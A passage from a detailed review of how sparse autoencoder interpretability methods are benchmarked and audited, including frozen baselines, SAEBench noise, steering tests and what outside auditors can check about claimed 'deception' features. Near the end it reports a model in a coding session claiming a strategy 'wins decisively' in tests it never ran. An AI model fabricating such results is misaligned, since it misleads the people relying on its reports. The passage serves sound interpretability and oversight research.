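The second version made some features far more common than others, as in language. The most common feature appeared in about 6% of inputs and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Three of the four architectures explained about 71% of the variance and recovered 7–9% of the features. BatchTopK recovered 297 features and JumpReLU recovered 225. TopK did better, but the researchers regard this as an artefact of the synthetic data because its advantage disappeared on real activations.

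Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. If BatchTopK's 297 were exactly the 297 most common, they would account for about 60% of all feature occurrences, which makes the high explained variance less surprising. Recovering 9% of features is therefore much more useful than it sounds for getting a general picture of an activation, but less useful than it sounds for an auditor looking for something rare, such as deception, because nearly all the rare features are missing.

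### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so on real activations Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random ones:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE trains.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so training can change only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
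- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.

All of these were trained on 500 million tokens, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. According to the paper's summary, the baselines match trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90 for trained SAEs), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). Causal editing tests whether changing latents changes the model's answers in the intended way.

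No single baseline achieved all three results. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. These are the full results for BatchTopK with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
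| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The soft-frozen decoder was the only baseline to match the trained SAE on editing, but it was well behind on probing. The frozen decoder was close to the trained SAE on probing but far behind on editing.

### How random the baselines are

A soft-frozen latent can still learn quite a lot. A cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random start allows an angle of 37 degrees, so its final direction can be 0.8 times the start plus 0.6 times a learned direction. A latent that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, about as close as the main "starts with S" latent in *A is for Absorption* came to the classifier's direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random start has practically no chance of being within 37 degrees of a given feature. This practically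 rules out exact alignment, but a latent can be useful without it.

Their own results with tighter limits show how much the remaining freedom matters:

| Minimum similarity to the starting direction | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 79% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 73% | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 69% | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 43% | 0.669 | 0.562 |

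At 0.95, the learned part makes up at most a tenth of a direction's squared length. Even so, it raises explained variance from 43% to 69% and the editing score from 0.56 to 0.68. The soft-frozen SAE is therefore better described as a constrained SAE than as a random one. (The frozen decoder in the earlier table reached 57% because its random directions followed the overall shape of the data, so that baseline had some information about the activations too.)

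The encoder is a bigger problem because it trains freely in both frozen-decoder baselines and alone determines when a latent fires, which is all that interpretability scores and sparse probing measure. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin's audit from May 2026, shows this by shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so that every latent kept its firing pattern but got another latent's direction. Chanin also tested a version with entirely random weights and a threshold chosen to give the same L0.

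| | Interpretability | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Entirely random | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

Shuffling had no effect on interpretability or probing, so a frozen decoder is a weak baseline for either. A frozen encoder is a better baseline, and it did worse than the fully trained SAE. Only about 30% of the frozen-encoder SAE's latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

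*Sanity Checks* asks in its title whether SAEs beat random baselines. These results show that trained SAEs clearly beat entirely random ones on this model and layer. But the random SAE still reaches a surprisingly high probing accuracy of 0.744. Guessing would give about 0.5, so without any training, the random SAE gets two-thirds of the original SAE's advantage over guessing. With 16,384 latents to choose from, a few are bound to correlate with any given concept, so 74% accuracy reported without a baseline is no evidence that an SAE learned anything.

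Korznikov and colleagues also tested a second layer of Gemma and one layer of Llama 3 8B. The trained SAE was significantly better than frozen SAEs on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on one-latent probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. They write that roughly a quarter of the probing and editing gaps were not significant, but 19 out of 60 is closer to a third. Each SAE had only three seeds, so a gap that isn't significant may still be real.

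On the Llama layer, the editing test could hardly have shown a difference between trained and frozen SAEs. One frozen JumpReLU SAE failed completely, explaining none of the variance and scoring exactly 0.5 on probing, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.527. A near-tie on this test is therefore little evidence that a frozen SAE is as good as a trained one.

The researchers describe their work as a critique of evaluation methods rather than a rejection of SAEs, and the evidence supports that reading. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new type of SAE and comparing them on each test separately. I think the baseline should also be random in the part that the test measures, which means using a frozen encoder for labels and probing.

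### SynthSAEBench

The 3,200-feature test leaves out correlated features and hierarchies, both of which cause trouble in practice. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes both in a larger artificial dataset. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and an average of 34 features are present in each input. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. A tree might have "animal" at the root, "dog" below it and "golden retriever" below that. A feature can appear only if its parent does, and features with the same parent never appear together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for real language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features.

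They score the SAE's directions and its firing separately. For directions, they pair latents with features one to one, using the Hungarian algorithm, and average the absolute cosine similarity of the pairs. They call this the mean correlation coefficient, or MCC. For firing, they treat each latent as a detector for the feature closest to its direction and compute

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

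MCC and F1 can disagree. Suppose a feature is present in 100 inputs, and a latent points exactly along it but fires on 200 inputs, including 80 of those 100. The latent's similarity to the feature is 1, which is perfect for MCC. Its precision is 40% and its recall 80%, so its F1 is only 0.53.

No SAE came close to a perfect score. Matryoshka SAEs did best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88, even though they reconstructed the activations relatively poorly. Logistic regression, trained on the same activations with the correct answers, averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear classifier can therefore read information in the activations that the SAEs fail to extract. This is stronger evidence against SAEs than the 3,200-feature test, because interference is much lower here. By the earlier calculation, each input would have, on average, far less than one absent feature that reads as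 strongly as a present one.

Knowing the true L0 didn't determine which L0 to use. A higher L0 improved recall and reduced precision. For most architectures, F1 fell steadily as L0 rose from 15 to 45, while MCC stayed level or rose slightly. One reason may be that 4,096 latents can't cover all 16,384 features, so on average, fewer than 34 of the features the SAE can represent are present. But someone who wants accurate directions would choose a higher L0 than someone who wants accurate detectors.

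The benchmark also showed that reconstruction can improve without the SAE finding features. Matching Pursuit SAEs choose latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits the part of the input not yet reconstructed. They explained the most variance of any type tested. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more variance, but their MCC and F1 fell. The extra flexibility apparently let them fit the accidental overlaps between features.

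Researchers don't yet agree on which architecture does best on this data. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four architectures on it and measured how close the nearest latent was to each feature. TopK scored highest, with 0.83 at k = 100, and Matryoshka scored lowest, with 0.38. They used a different score and different training settings, either of which could explain the reversal.

### What SAEBench measures

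SAEBench is the standard collection of tests for SAEs trained on real language models. Karvonen and colleagues used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven types. Five of its eight tests are loss recovered, automated interpretability, sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL, the causal-editing test. A sixth, unlearning, suppresses latents that fire on biology text and checks whether the model gets worse at answering questions about dangerous biology but not about other subjects.

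The other two measure how removing latents affects a classifier. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that relies on a spurious cue. For example, a classifier trained to identify professions from texts in which every doctor is a man and every nurse is a woman relies partly on gender. The tester sets the N latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the lost accuracy this restores. If the biased classifier is right 60% of the time on balanced data, an unbiased one 95%, and the repaired one 74%, the score is (74 − 60)/(95 − 60) = 0.4.

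Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. The tester removes the N latents that matter most to one classifier and compares how much accuracy each classifier loses. If that classifier loses 12 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score is 0.10. A high score means that different concepts depend on different latents.

Matryoshka SAEs with 65,000 latents did particularly well on absorption, probing, SCR and RAVEL, despite slightly worse reconstruction. Many of the scores depend strongly on L0. Karvonen and colleagues therefore advise comparing architectures at several L0 values between 20 and 200, since a new method tested at only one value might look better just because it is more or less sparse.

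### How large a difference has to be

Chanin's audit put six of SAEBench's quality tests, including a newer version of sparse probing, through three checks. For the first, he ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. The seed affects such things as which latents the test samples, so any difference between the runs is noise. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, the smallest difference between two single runs that he counts as reliable is

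2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

The 2.78 is the usual multiplier for 95% confidence when s comes from only five runs. These are the results for a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents:

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer probing, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Original probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Original probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
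| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |

For TPP with N = 10, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score itself. The newer version of probing is much less noisy than the original, probably because it uses 113 datasets instead of five.

The interpretability gap of 0.03 in the summary of *Sanity Checks* is too small to show that the trained SAE is better, though it doesn't show that the two are equal. The gap is almost twice the threshold of 0.016, and the soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE, which averaged 0.88, has a gap of 0.02, only slightly above the threshold. But that threshold comes from a different SAE and from tests of 1,000 latents, and Korznikov and colleagues tested only 200. When Chanin used 200 latents, the standard deviation was 0.010, which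 puts the threshold at about 0.04, or 0.06 after allowing for his having done only three runs. The gap of 0.096 between the original SAE and the entirely random one exceeds all of these thresholds.

### Two tests that fail

A test can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing, so Chanin's second check compared benchmark scores with the true quality of SAEs. He trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench and scored them on artificial versions of probing, SCR and TPP. Probing did fairly well. On features the SAEs had room to learn, its rank correlation with MCC was between 0.48 and 0.87, depending on the task and the number of latents. But it had trouble distinguishing good SAEs from mediocre ones. With 16 latents, almost every SAE identified single features with more than 99% accuracy, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

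TPP with N = 10 had almost no correlation with MCC (−0.03). SCR with N = 10 had a correlation of 0.65, but it gave 11 of the 35 trained SAEs a better score than a perfect SAE built from the true features. SCR with N = 500 had a correlation of −0.64, so SAEs with higher MCC tended to score worse.

The third check tracked four SAEs through training on Gemma 2 2B. TPP scores fell for all four when N was 50 or more, and SCR scores fell for both BatchTopK SAEs even at N = 10. Falling scores alone don't prove that a test is bad, because they may reflect a real change. For example, if training makes latents more specific, removing a fixed number of them will remove less of a broad concept. But that can't explain why a perfect SAE would score lower than so many imperfect ones. Chanin recommends against using either test. This seems right, and if so, it weakens any claim about an architecture that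 is based on them.

### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers usually want to compare SAEs that differ in one setting, such as a penalty or a schedule. To see whether the tests can support such comparisons, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. He trained each variant from three seeds and scored each run at nine points during training. He then divided the variation in each score into parts due to the variant, the seed and changes during training.

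He looked at 34 scores, counting different settings of the same test separately. In only seven of them, the variant accounted for more than 20% of the variation, a level that pure noise would reach less than one time in a thousand. Four of the seven don't concern meaning: mean squared error, explained variance, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, and the share of latents that ever fire. The other three were the newer probing test with one latent, the same test with five, and RAVEL's combined score. For the original probing test with one latent, the variant accounted for 5% of the variation and the seed for 71%. For interpretability, the variant accounted for 16%.

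For nine of the 34 scores, a different variant ranked first with each of the three seeds. With four variants, random scores would do this 37.5% of the time, or for about 13 of the 34 on average, so the variance shares are better evidence of how reliable the scores are.

It is also possible that the four variants hardly differed in quality, in which case a good test should not separate them. The scores agreed much better when Chanin compared BatchTopK with Matryoshka SAEs at two values of k. Their average rank correlation was 0.44 for those four SAEs, compared with 0.08 for the four similar ones. SAEBench can therefore support a claim that one kind of SAE is better than a very different kind, but a small improvement over a similar kind is only credible if it holds across several training seeds.

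## Testing whether the model uses a feature

An accurate label shows that people can read a concept from a latent, but not that changing the latent would change the model's output or that the model uses the latent's direction to process the concept. Suppose a latent fires whenever a model lies. The lies may come from other computations that also happen to activate this latent, so removing it would not change the output. Or strengthening the latent might make the model state falsehoods only because it starts writing fiction rather than lying.

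### Whether latents make better probes

If latents separate concepts well, sparse probing might beat ordinary probes (classifiers trained directly on the activations), especially when training data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they trained logistic regression on 16 or 128 latents from Gemma 2 9B and compared it with five kinds of ordinary probe.

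If you try many SAEs, one of them will beat the ordinary probes on some task by luck. The team therefore used validation data to pick the best method for each task, once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the picks on new data. With plenty of training data, SAE probes were picked for 14 tasks, but including them slightly lowered average performance. They also didn't help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or training labels were wrong. They often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts.

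One latent, for example, separated English sentences containing "living room" from other sentences with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) On French translations, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it never fired on the French phrase.

How often SAE probes beat ordinary probes depended heavily on the baseline. When both used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. Taking each latent's maximum over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the ordinary probes also used the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

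Someone who already has labelled examples of deception should therefore start with an ordinary probe. SAEs could still help people find things they weren't looking for. One latent distinguished AI-written from human text by firing on punctuation, which revealed that the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. But the team later found the same flaw in the dataset with logistic regression. They caution that even a model's true features might give probes only a small advantage, so these results don't prove that the latents are wrong.

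### Ablation and steering

To test whether a latent affects the output, researchers change it and let the model continue from the edited activation. If z is the latent's strength, d its decoder direction and α the new strength, the edited activation is

x + (α − z)d

Changing only the feature's contribution to the model's activation keeps whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Passing on only the SAE's edited reconstruction would remove that part as well, so the tester couldn't tell which change caused the effect.

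Ablation sets α to zero or to the latent's average strength, steering usually sets it higher than normal, and patching sets it to the latent's strength on another input. In the toy example, the noisy French passage has activation (0.9, 0.2), and the French latent has strength 0.8. Ablating the latent to zero gives (0.1, 0.2), and steering it to a strength of 3 gives (3.1, 0.2).

Any large enough edit can disrupt a model, so testers should compare ablating a latent with other edits of the same size, such as removing other latents active on the same text. If ablation has no effect, the model may still use the concept, because another latent may also represent it. For steering, testers should compare the latent's direction with random directions of the same length and check that the text is still fluent and on topic. They should also choose the steering strength on one set of prompts and measure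 its effect on another.

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows that two latents with clear meanings can behave differently when steered. A latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fired on the word "primary". Moderate steering had no visible effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 was associated with "hair" through the words it promoted, not the words it fired on. Steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

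An output score tests whether a latent affects what the model writes. To compute it, researchers list the 20 tokens that the latent's decoder direction most directly promotes, strengthen the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure whether the model becomes more likely to produce one of those tokens. Latents in early layers mostly matched the words they fired on, while latents in late layers mostly matched the words they promoted. Few did both. Keeping only latents with high output scores roughly doubled how often steered text contained the intended words, while keeping random subsets of the same size made no significant difference.

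### Why firing doesn't predict effects

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that firing patterns generally can't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose every activation in the data has the form (x₁, 0). A model that outputs x₁ and one that outputs x₁ + 5x₂ then give the same output on all the data, but adding 1 to the second coordinate raises only the second model's output, by 5. Steering often moves activations in directions that the data don't cover, so correlations and probes can't determine its effect without further assumptions.

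Gradients can be used to predict how an edit will change the model's output. If F is the log-probability of an answer and Δ is the edit, the predicted change is Δ·∇F(x), which takes one backward pass to compute. Guo and colleagues tested this on four pairs of language models and SAEs. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of change in 91–97% of cases, compared with 17–35% for a linear probe. The probe scored below the 50% expected by chance, probably in part because it read only the final token and so predicted no change for latents that fired only on earlier tokens.

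In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent that a statistical method ranked as most important barely changed this probability. Removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, with an edit only a quarter as large. This example is an illustration chosen after the fact, but ranking latents by statistical association can also miss the best ones for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that some random subsets of the leading candidates steer better than the top-ranked ones.

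### Editing one attribute

An intervention on a feature can change other outputs as well as the intended one. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this. The tester runs the model on "Paris is in the continent of", but replaces the supposed continent feature with its value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from "Europe" to "Asia", but the same edit on "People in Paris speak" should leave "French" unchanged. Taking the value from a real sentence also avoids setting the feature to a strength that never occurs naturally.

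The cause score is the share of edits that change the target attribute as intended, and the isolation score is the share of other attributes that stay the same. The final score is their average. On Llama 2 7B, an SAE scored 48.6% on cities and other entities it hadn't seen, compared with 60.1% for a method trained on examples of correct edits. Swapping the whole activation scored 40.5%.

The SAE scored higher than the crude swap but no better than leaving the model unedited, which would score about 50%. Without an edit, no target attribute would change and every other attribute would stay correct, since the test focuses on facts the model already knows. This was an early SAE, though, and the edit discarded its reconstruction error, which probably lowered the score. The same arithmetic may explain why the failed frozen SAE scored 0.485 on Llama 3 8B.

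In the version used in SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues train a mask that chooses which latents to copy from Tokyo to Paris. A high score shows that some set of latents can make the edit, but not that the latents' labels are correct, and SAEs whose directions stay close to random ones can also score well. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* points out that the default questions are specific to Gemma 2 2B.

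A low isolation score can have causes other than a flaw in the SAE. Even the supervised methods in the original study had trouble separating a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, so the model itself may not keep these attributes apart.

### Steering against simple baselines

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with other ways of detecting concepts and steering models. For each of four layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, they took 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents. A language model gave each steered answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero.

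| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen from labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means finds a direction by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It is one of the simplest steering methods, and it beat SAEs on both tasks.

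The last two rows separate problems with the labels from problems with the dictionary. Choosing latents from 144 labelled examples per concept brought detection close to the best methods, so the SAEs often had a suitable latent that selection by label had missed. Kantamneni and colleagues found one such latent, which detected Italian places with an AUC of 0.989 but was labelled "names of researchers and scientific authors". But better selection didn't improve steering at all, which bad labels alone can't explain.

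Arad and colleagues reran the steering test on Gemma 2 9B and report that filtering by output score makes SAEs two to three times better. Much of that gain came before any filtering. Wu and colleagues' SAE scores for the two layers were 0.191 and 0.140, while Arad and colleagues got 0.293 and 0.387 without the filter and 0.546 and 0.470 with it. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents failed the filter, while the other methods' averages cover all 500 concepts. *From Input to Output* (2026) accounts for this by comparing scores at each share of concepts kept. In that comparison, a filter based on both what makes a latent fire and how it affects the output beats the output score by 30.5%.

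### Labels or dictionaries

In May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen replied in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench had underestimated SAEs. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for latents whose firing matched a tag. They scored each match with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is, dropped rare tags and latents with low output scores, and kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum. Then they steered Gemma 2 9B with those latents and used the tags as labels.

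Steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several forums but fell short of prompting. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model with a strengthened "alcohol" latent answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. The SAEs were very sparse, with an L0 of about 10, but versions with a higher L0 steered about as well. Removing the output-score filter also made little difference.

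AxBench had already tried choosing latents from labelled data, without success, so labelled data alone can't explain the improvement. The starting point of each test probably matters more. AxBench starts with a concept and has to find a latent for it, while Jørgensen and Hansen start with the whole dictionary and keep the latents that match some tag unusually well. Prompting also improved with tags, so they are easier targets than most automatic labels. But the selected latents steered better than random ones even under their original Neuronpedia labels, so part of the gain came from picking better latents.

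I think the two papers together show that these dictionaries contain some latents that steer well, and that the public labels are a poor way to find them. They don't show that a dictionary has a good latent for any particular concept. Someone worried about deception starts with the concept and has to find a latent for it, as in AxBench. The reply's success may also be specific to Gemma, since the pair couldn't steer Llama 3.1 8B well with that model's public SAEs.

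A dictionary can be useful even without labels. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Morise (2026) steered a model to ask a particular kind of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. The method combined up to 100 latents according to how often each fired on the target kind of text, without requiring anyone to know what the latents meant. On Gemma 2 9B, this worked better than an instruction in the prompt for five of seven kinds of question. However, the task is narrow, and stronger steering made the text less fluent.

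### Whether interpretable SAEs steer better

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five architectures and six sparsity levels. They scored the SAEs for interpretability with SAEBench and for steering with AxBench. The rank correlation between the two scores, Kendall's τ, was 0.298, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.159 to 0.419. If we ignore ties, this means the more interpretable SAE of a pair was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

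The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs:

| L0 | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

With only 15 SAEs in each row, the trend is uncertain. Each row also mixes the three language models, so a model that scores well on both tests could create a correlation by itself. Noise in either score would instead hide a real correlation. The table shows how well interpretability predicts steering at each L0, not how good the steering is, so it doesn't conflict with Jørgensen and Hansen's finding that sparsity hardly matters for steering.

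Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much strengthening them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This improved steering by about 52% compared with selecting by output score, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared. In their outline of the method, they correlate interpretability with the improvement from selection, not with the final steering score. If that is what they measured, more interpretable SAEs may still have steered somewhat better after selection. Either way, a correlation of 0.3 is too weak to justify choosing an SAE for steering by its interpretability score.

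### The neuron baseline

Researchers also use SAEs to find circuits, small sets of units that together produce a behaviour. If a behaviour depends on thousands of neurons but only a hundred latents, the latents give a much shorter explanation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that ordinary neurons can give explanations that are just as short.

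They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "the parents are" and "the parent is". To test a circuit, they set every unit outside it to its average and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right verb. If m is that preference, then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with nothing) / (m with the full model − m with nothing)

where "nothing" means that every unit is at its average. If the full model's preference is 4, the circuit's is 3.6 and the empty model's is 0, faithfulness is 90%. As a control, they also set the circuit itself to average and left everything else alone. If the preference stays high, the circuit has missed other units that can do the same job.

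Earlier comparisons usually measured a feed-forward block's output, where a linear map has already mixed its neurons. Using the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of tracing each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs, and about 200 neurons then gave nearly perfect results on both tests.

The team also traced how the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They grouped 23 neurons by their automatically generated descriptions. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the group described as representing states in general never altered the top answer, so a fitting description again did not guarantee an effect.

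This weakens the argument that researchers need SAEs to find small causal circuits. Neurons are also exact parts of the model, with no reconstruction error and no dependence on an SAE's random seed. But a neuron that plays one clear role in verb agreement may still respond to unrelated things elsewhere, the problem researchers originally trained SAEs to solve, and a circuit of 200 neurons is hard to interpret. Arora and colleagues recommend that new dictionary methods include a comparison with neurons. On this evidence, an SAE that can't outperform neurons isn't worth training to find small causal circuits.

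### When a wrong label passes

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that successful steering would confirm what a latent represents, because steering is a causal experiment and doesn't depend on the quirks of a dataset. Success does show that the latent influences the output, but the latent could still mix two concepts, which may be common if L0 is too low.

Suppose a latent labelled "deception" has the direction (0.6, 0.8), where the first coordinate stands for deception and the second for fiction, and only the second affects how often the model states falsehoods in this layer. Steering along this direction with strength 5 adds (3, 4) to the activation. The model begins telling stories full of untrue statements, and a judge who counts falsehoods concludes that the label is right, even though steering by (5, 0), along deception alone, would not have changed the rate of falsehoods.

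Some of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples suggest that their labels are slightly off. The latent they matched to "training" made the model fill a drawing of a house with the word "hypertrophy", which means muscle growth. The "equipment" latent turned advice about eco-friendly holidays into advice about shoes. The judge gave both answers a score of zero for the labelled concept. They count the first score as a failure of the judge, but the latents may have narrower meanings than their labels.

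A RAVEL-style test could reveal that the latent is mixed by checking whether the edit also turns factual answers into stories, but only if the tester thinks to check for fiction. Ablating the latent on prompts where the model deceives without steering would also help. If the deception stops, fiction is unaffected, and equally large edits to other latents have much less effect, that is good evidence that the model uses the latent's direction for deception, at least on similar prompts.

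## What outside auditors can see and what audits have found

Checking when a latent fires requires the model's activations, and editing it requires the weights. An outsider examining a commercial model often has neither, so what the developer agrees to share limits how thoroughly the outsider can test a claim like "this latent is a deception feature."

### Levels of access

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) ranks access on a five-step scale by Casper and colleagues, which starts with observing a model's behaviour. Three levels matter most for claims about SAE latents. The table shows which of the four parts of a feature claim an auditor can test at each of these three, assuming the developer also shares the SAE at the second and third.

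| Access | Precision | Recall | Use | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | No | No | No | No |
| Activations, under contract | Yes | Yes, if the auditor chooses the text | Only if the developer runs the edits | Yes, with enough activations |
| Full weights and training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An auditor who sees only a model's outputs can still refute a conclusion drawn from its latents. Suppose a developer cites an inactive deception latent as evidence that a model is honest with customers, and the auditor catches the model deceiving a customer. The conclusion is wrong, but the auditor can't tell whether the latent's label was too broad, the latent failed to fire, or the dictionary had no latent for that kind of deception.

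With activations, the auditor can check where the latent fires. If the developer picks the text, they could leave out cases the latent misses, even by accident. Testing whether the latent recurs in a second SAE takes far more data. Each activation in Qwen3-8B has 4,096 entries, so at two bytes per entry, 500 million tokens come to about 4 terabytes. The auditor may find it easier to train the second SAE on the developer's computers.

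An auditor who has only the activations can't tell whether the model uses a latent, because testing that requires editing the activations while the model runs. The developer could run these edits on request, but the auditor would have to trust the results. The auditor would also have to trust that the activations came from the released model and not an earlier version.

Access to the full weights removes most of this dependence. Access to the training data helps mainly with recall, because the auditor can randomly sample the text the model learned from and look for examples of deception that the latent does not activate on.

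### Why the SAE has to be disclosed too

An auditor with full access to the model but not to the developer's SAE could train a new SAE, but many of its latents would probably differ from the developer's. Failing to find the "deception" latent in the new SAE would therefore not show that the developer's claim was false.

An auditor needs the original encoder, decoder and firing thresholds, along with the layer and any rescaling of the activations. The encoder alone isn't enough, because interpretability scores stay the same even when the decoder directions are wrong.

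The auditor needs to know what text the SAE was trained on, because L0 can change on other kinds of text. The auditor also needs the labels and the excerpts used to write them, so that it can test the labels on different text. The developer should also disclose how many latents it searched, because a good match picked from a million is weak evidence until someone tests it on new examples.

Anyone can download the SAEs in open releases such as Gemma Scope 2, along with the Gemma models they were trained on, so outsiders can run nearly all of these tests. They can't do the same for Claude, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights.

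### SAE features in Anthropic's system cards

A system card is the report a developer publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists SAE features among the interpretability methods it tried as "practical tools for investigating model behavior" in its alignment assessment.

The card for Claude Mythos Preview has a longer section on the model's internals, where Anthropic discusses monitoring activations during reinforcement learning and the "dual role" of features for "transgressive action". *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of these methods, describes an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The SAE's feature labels included "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Anthropic used gradients to find which latents mattered causally. An outsider would need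 the SAE and activations from the same version of the model to check those labels.

By September 2026, Anthropic had turned to another method, the natural language autoencoder, which converts an activation into a written explanation. The white-box section of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 relies on this method and doesn't cite SAE features. A Claude-based investigator used the autoencoder to review transcripts that monitoring had flagged, looking for places where the model's internal state differed from its output.

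In one coding session, the model reported that one of its two game strategies "wins decisively" in tests, although it had no tool for running code. The natural language autoencoder described the passage as a "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". Anyone with the transcript could confirm that the model never ran the tests, but they would also need its activations and the autoencoder to confirm that it represented the claim as false.

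Anthropic concluded that none of the behaviours it found this way indicated significant misalignment concerns. But all the activations came from an early snapshot, so even accurate readings would describe that snapshot rather than the released model. Written explanations can also be wrong, as feature labels can. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, warns that the explanations can contain false claims and depend on the layer, and that even repeated themes need independent validation.

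Outside evaluators test these models, but often with less access than such validation needs. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days. It studied whether the model could speed up AI research and did not try to assess its alignment. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again has a white-box section. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the card also covers testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

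### The hidden-objective exercise

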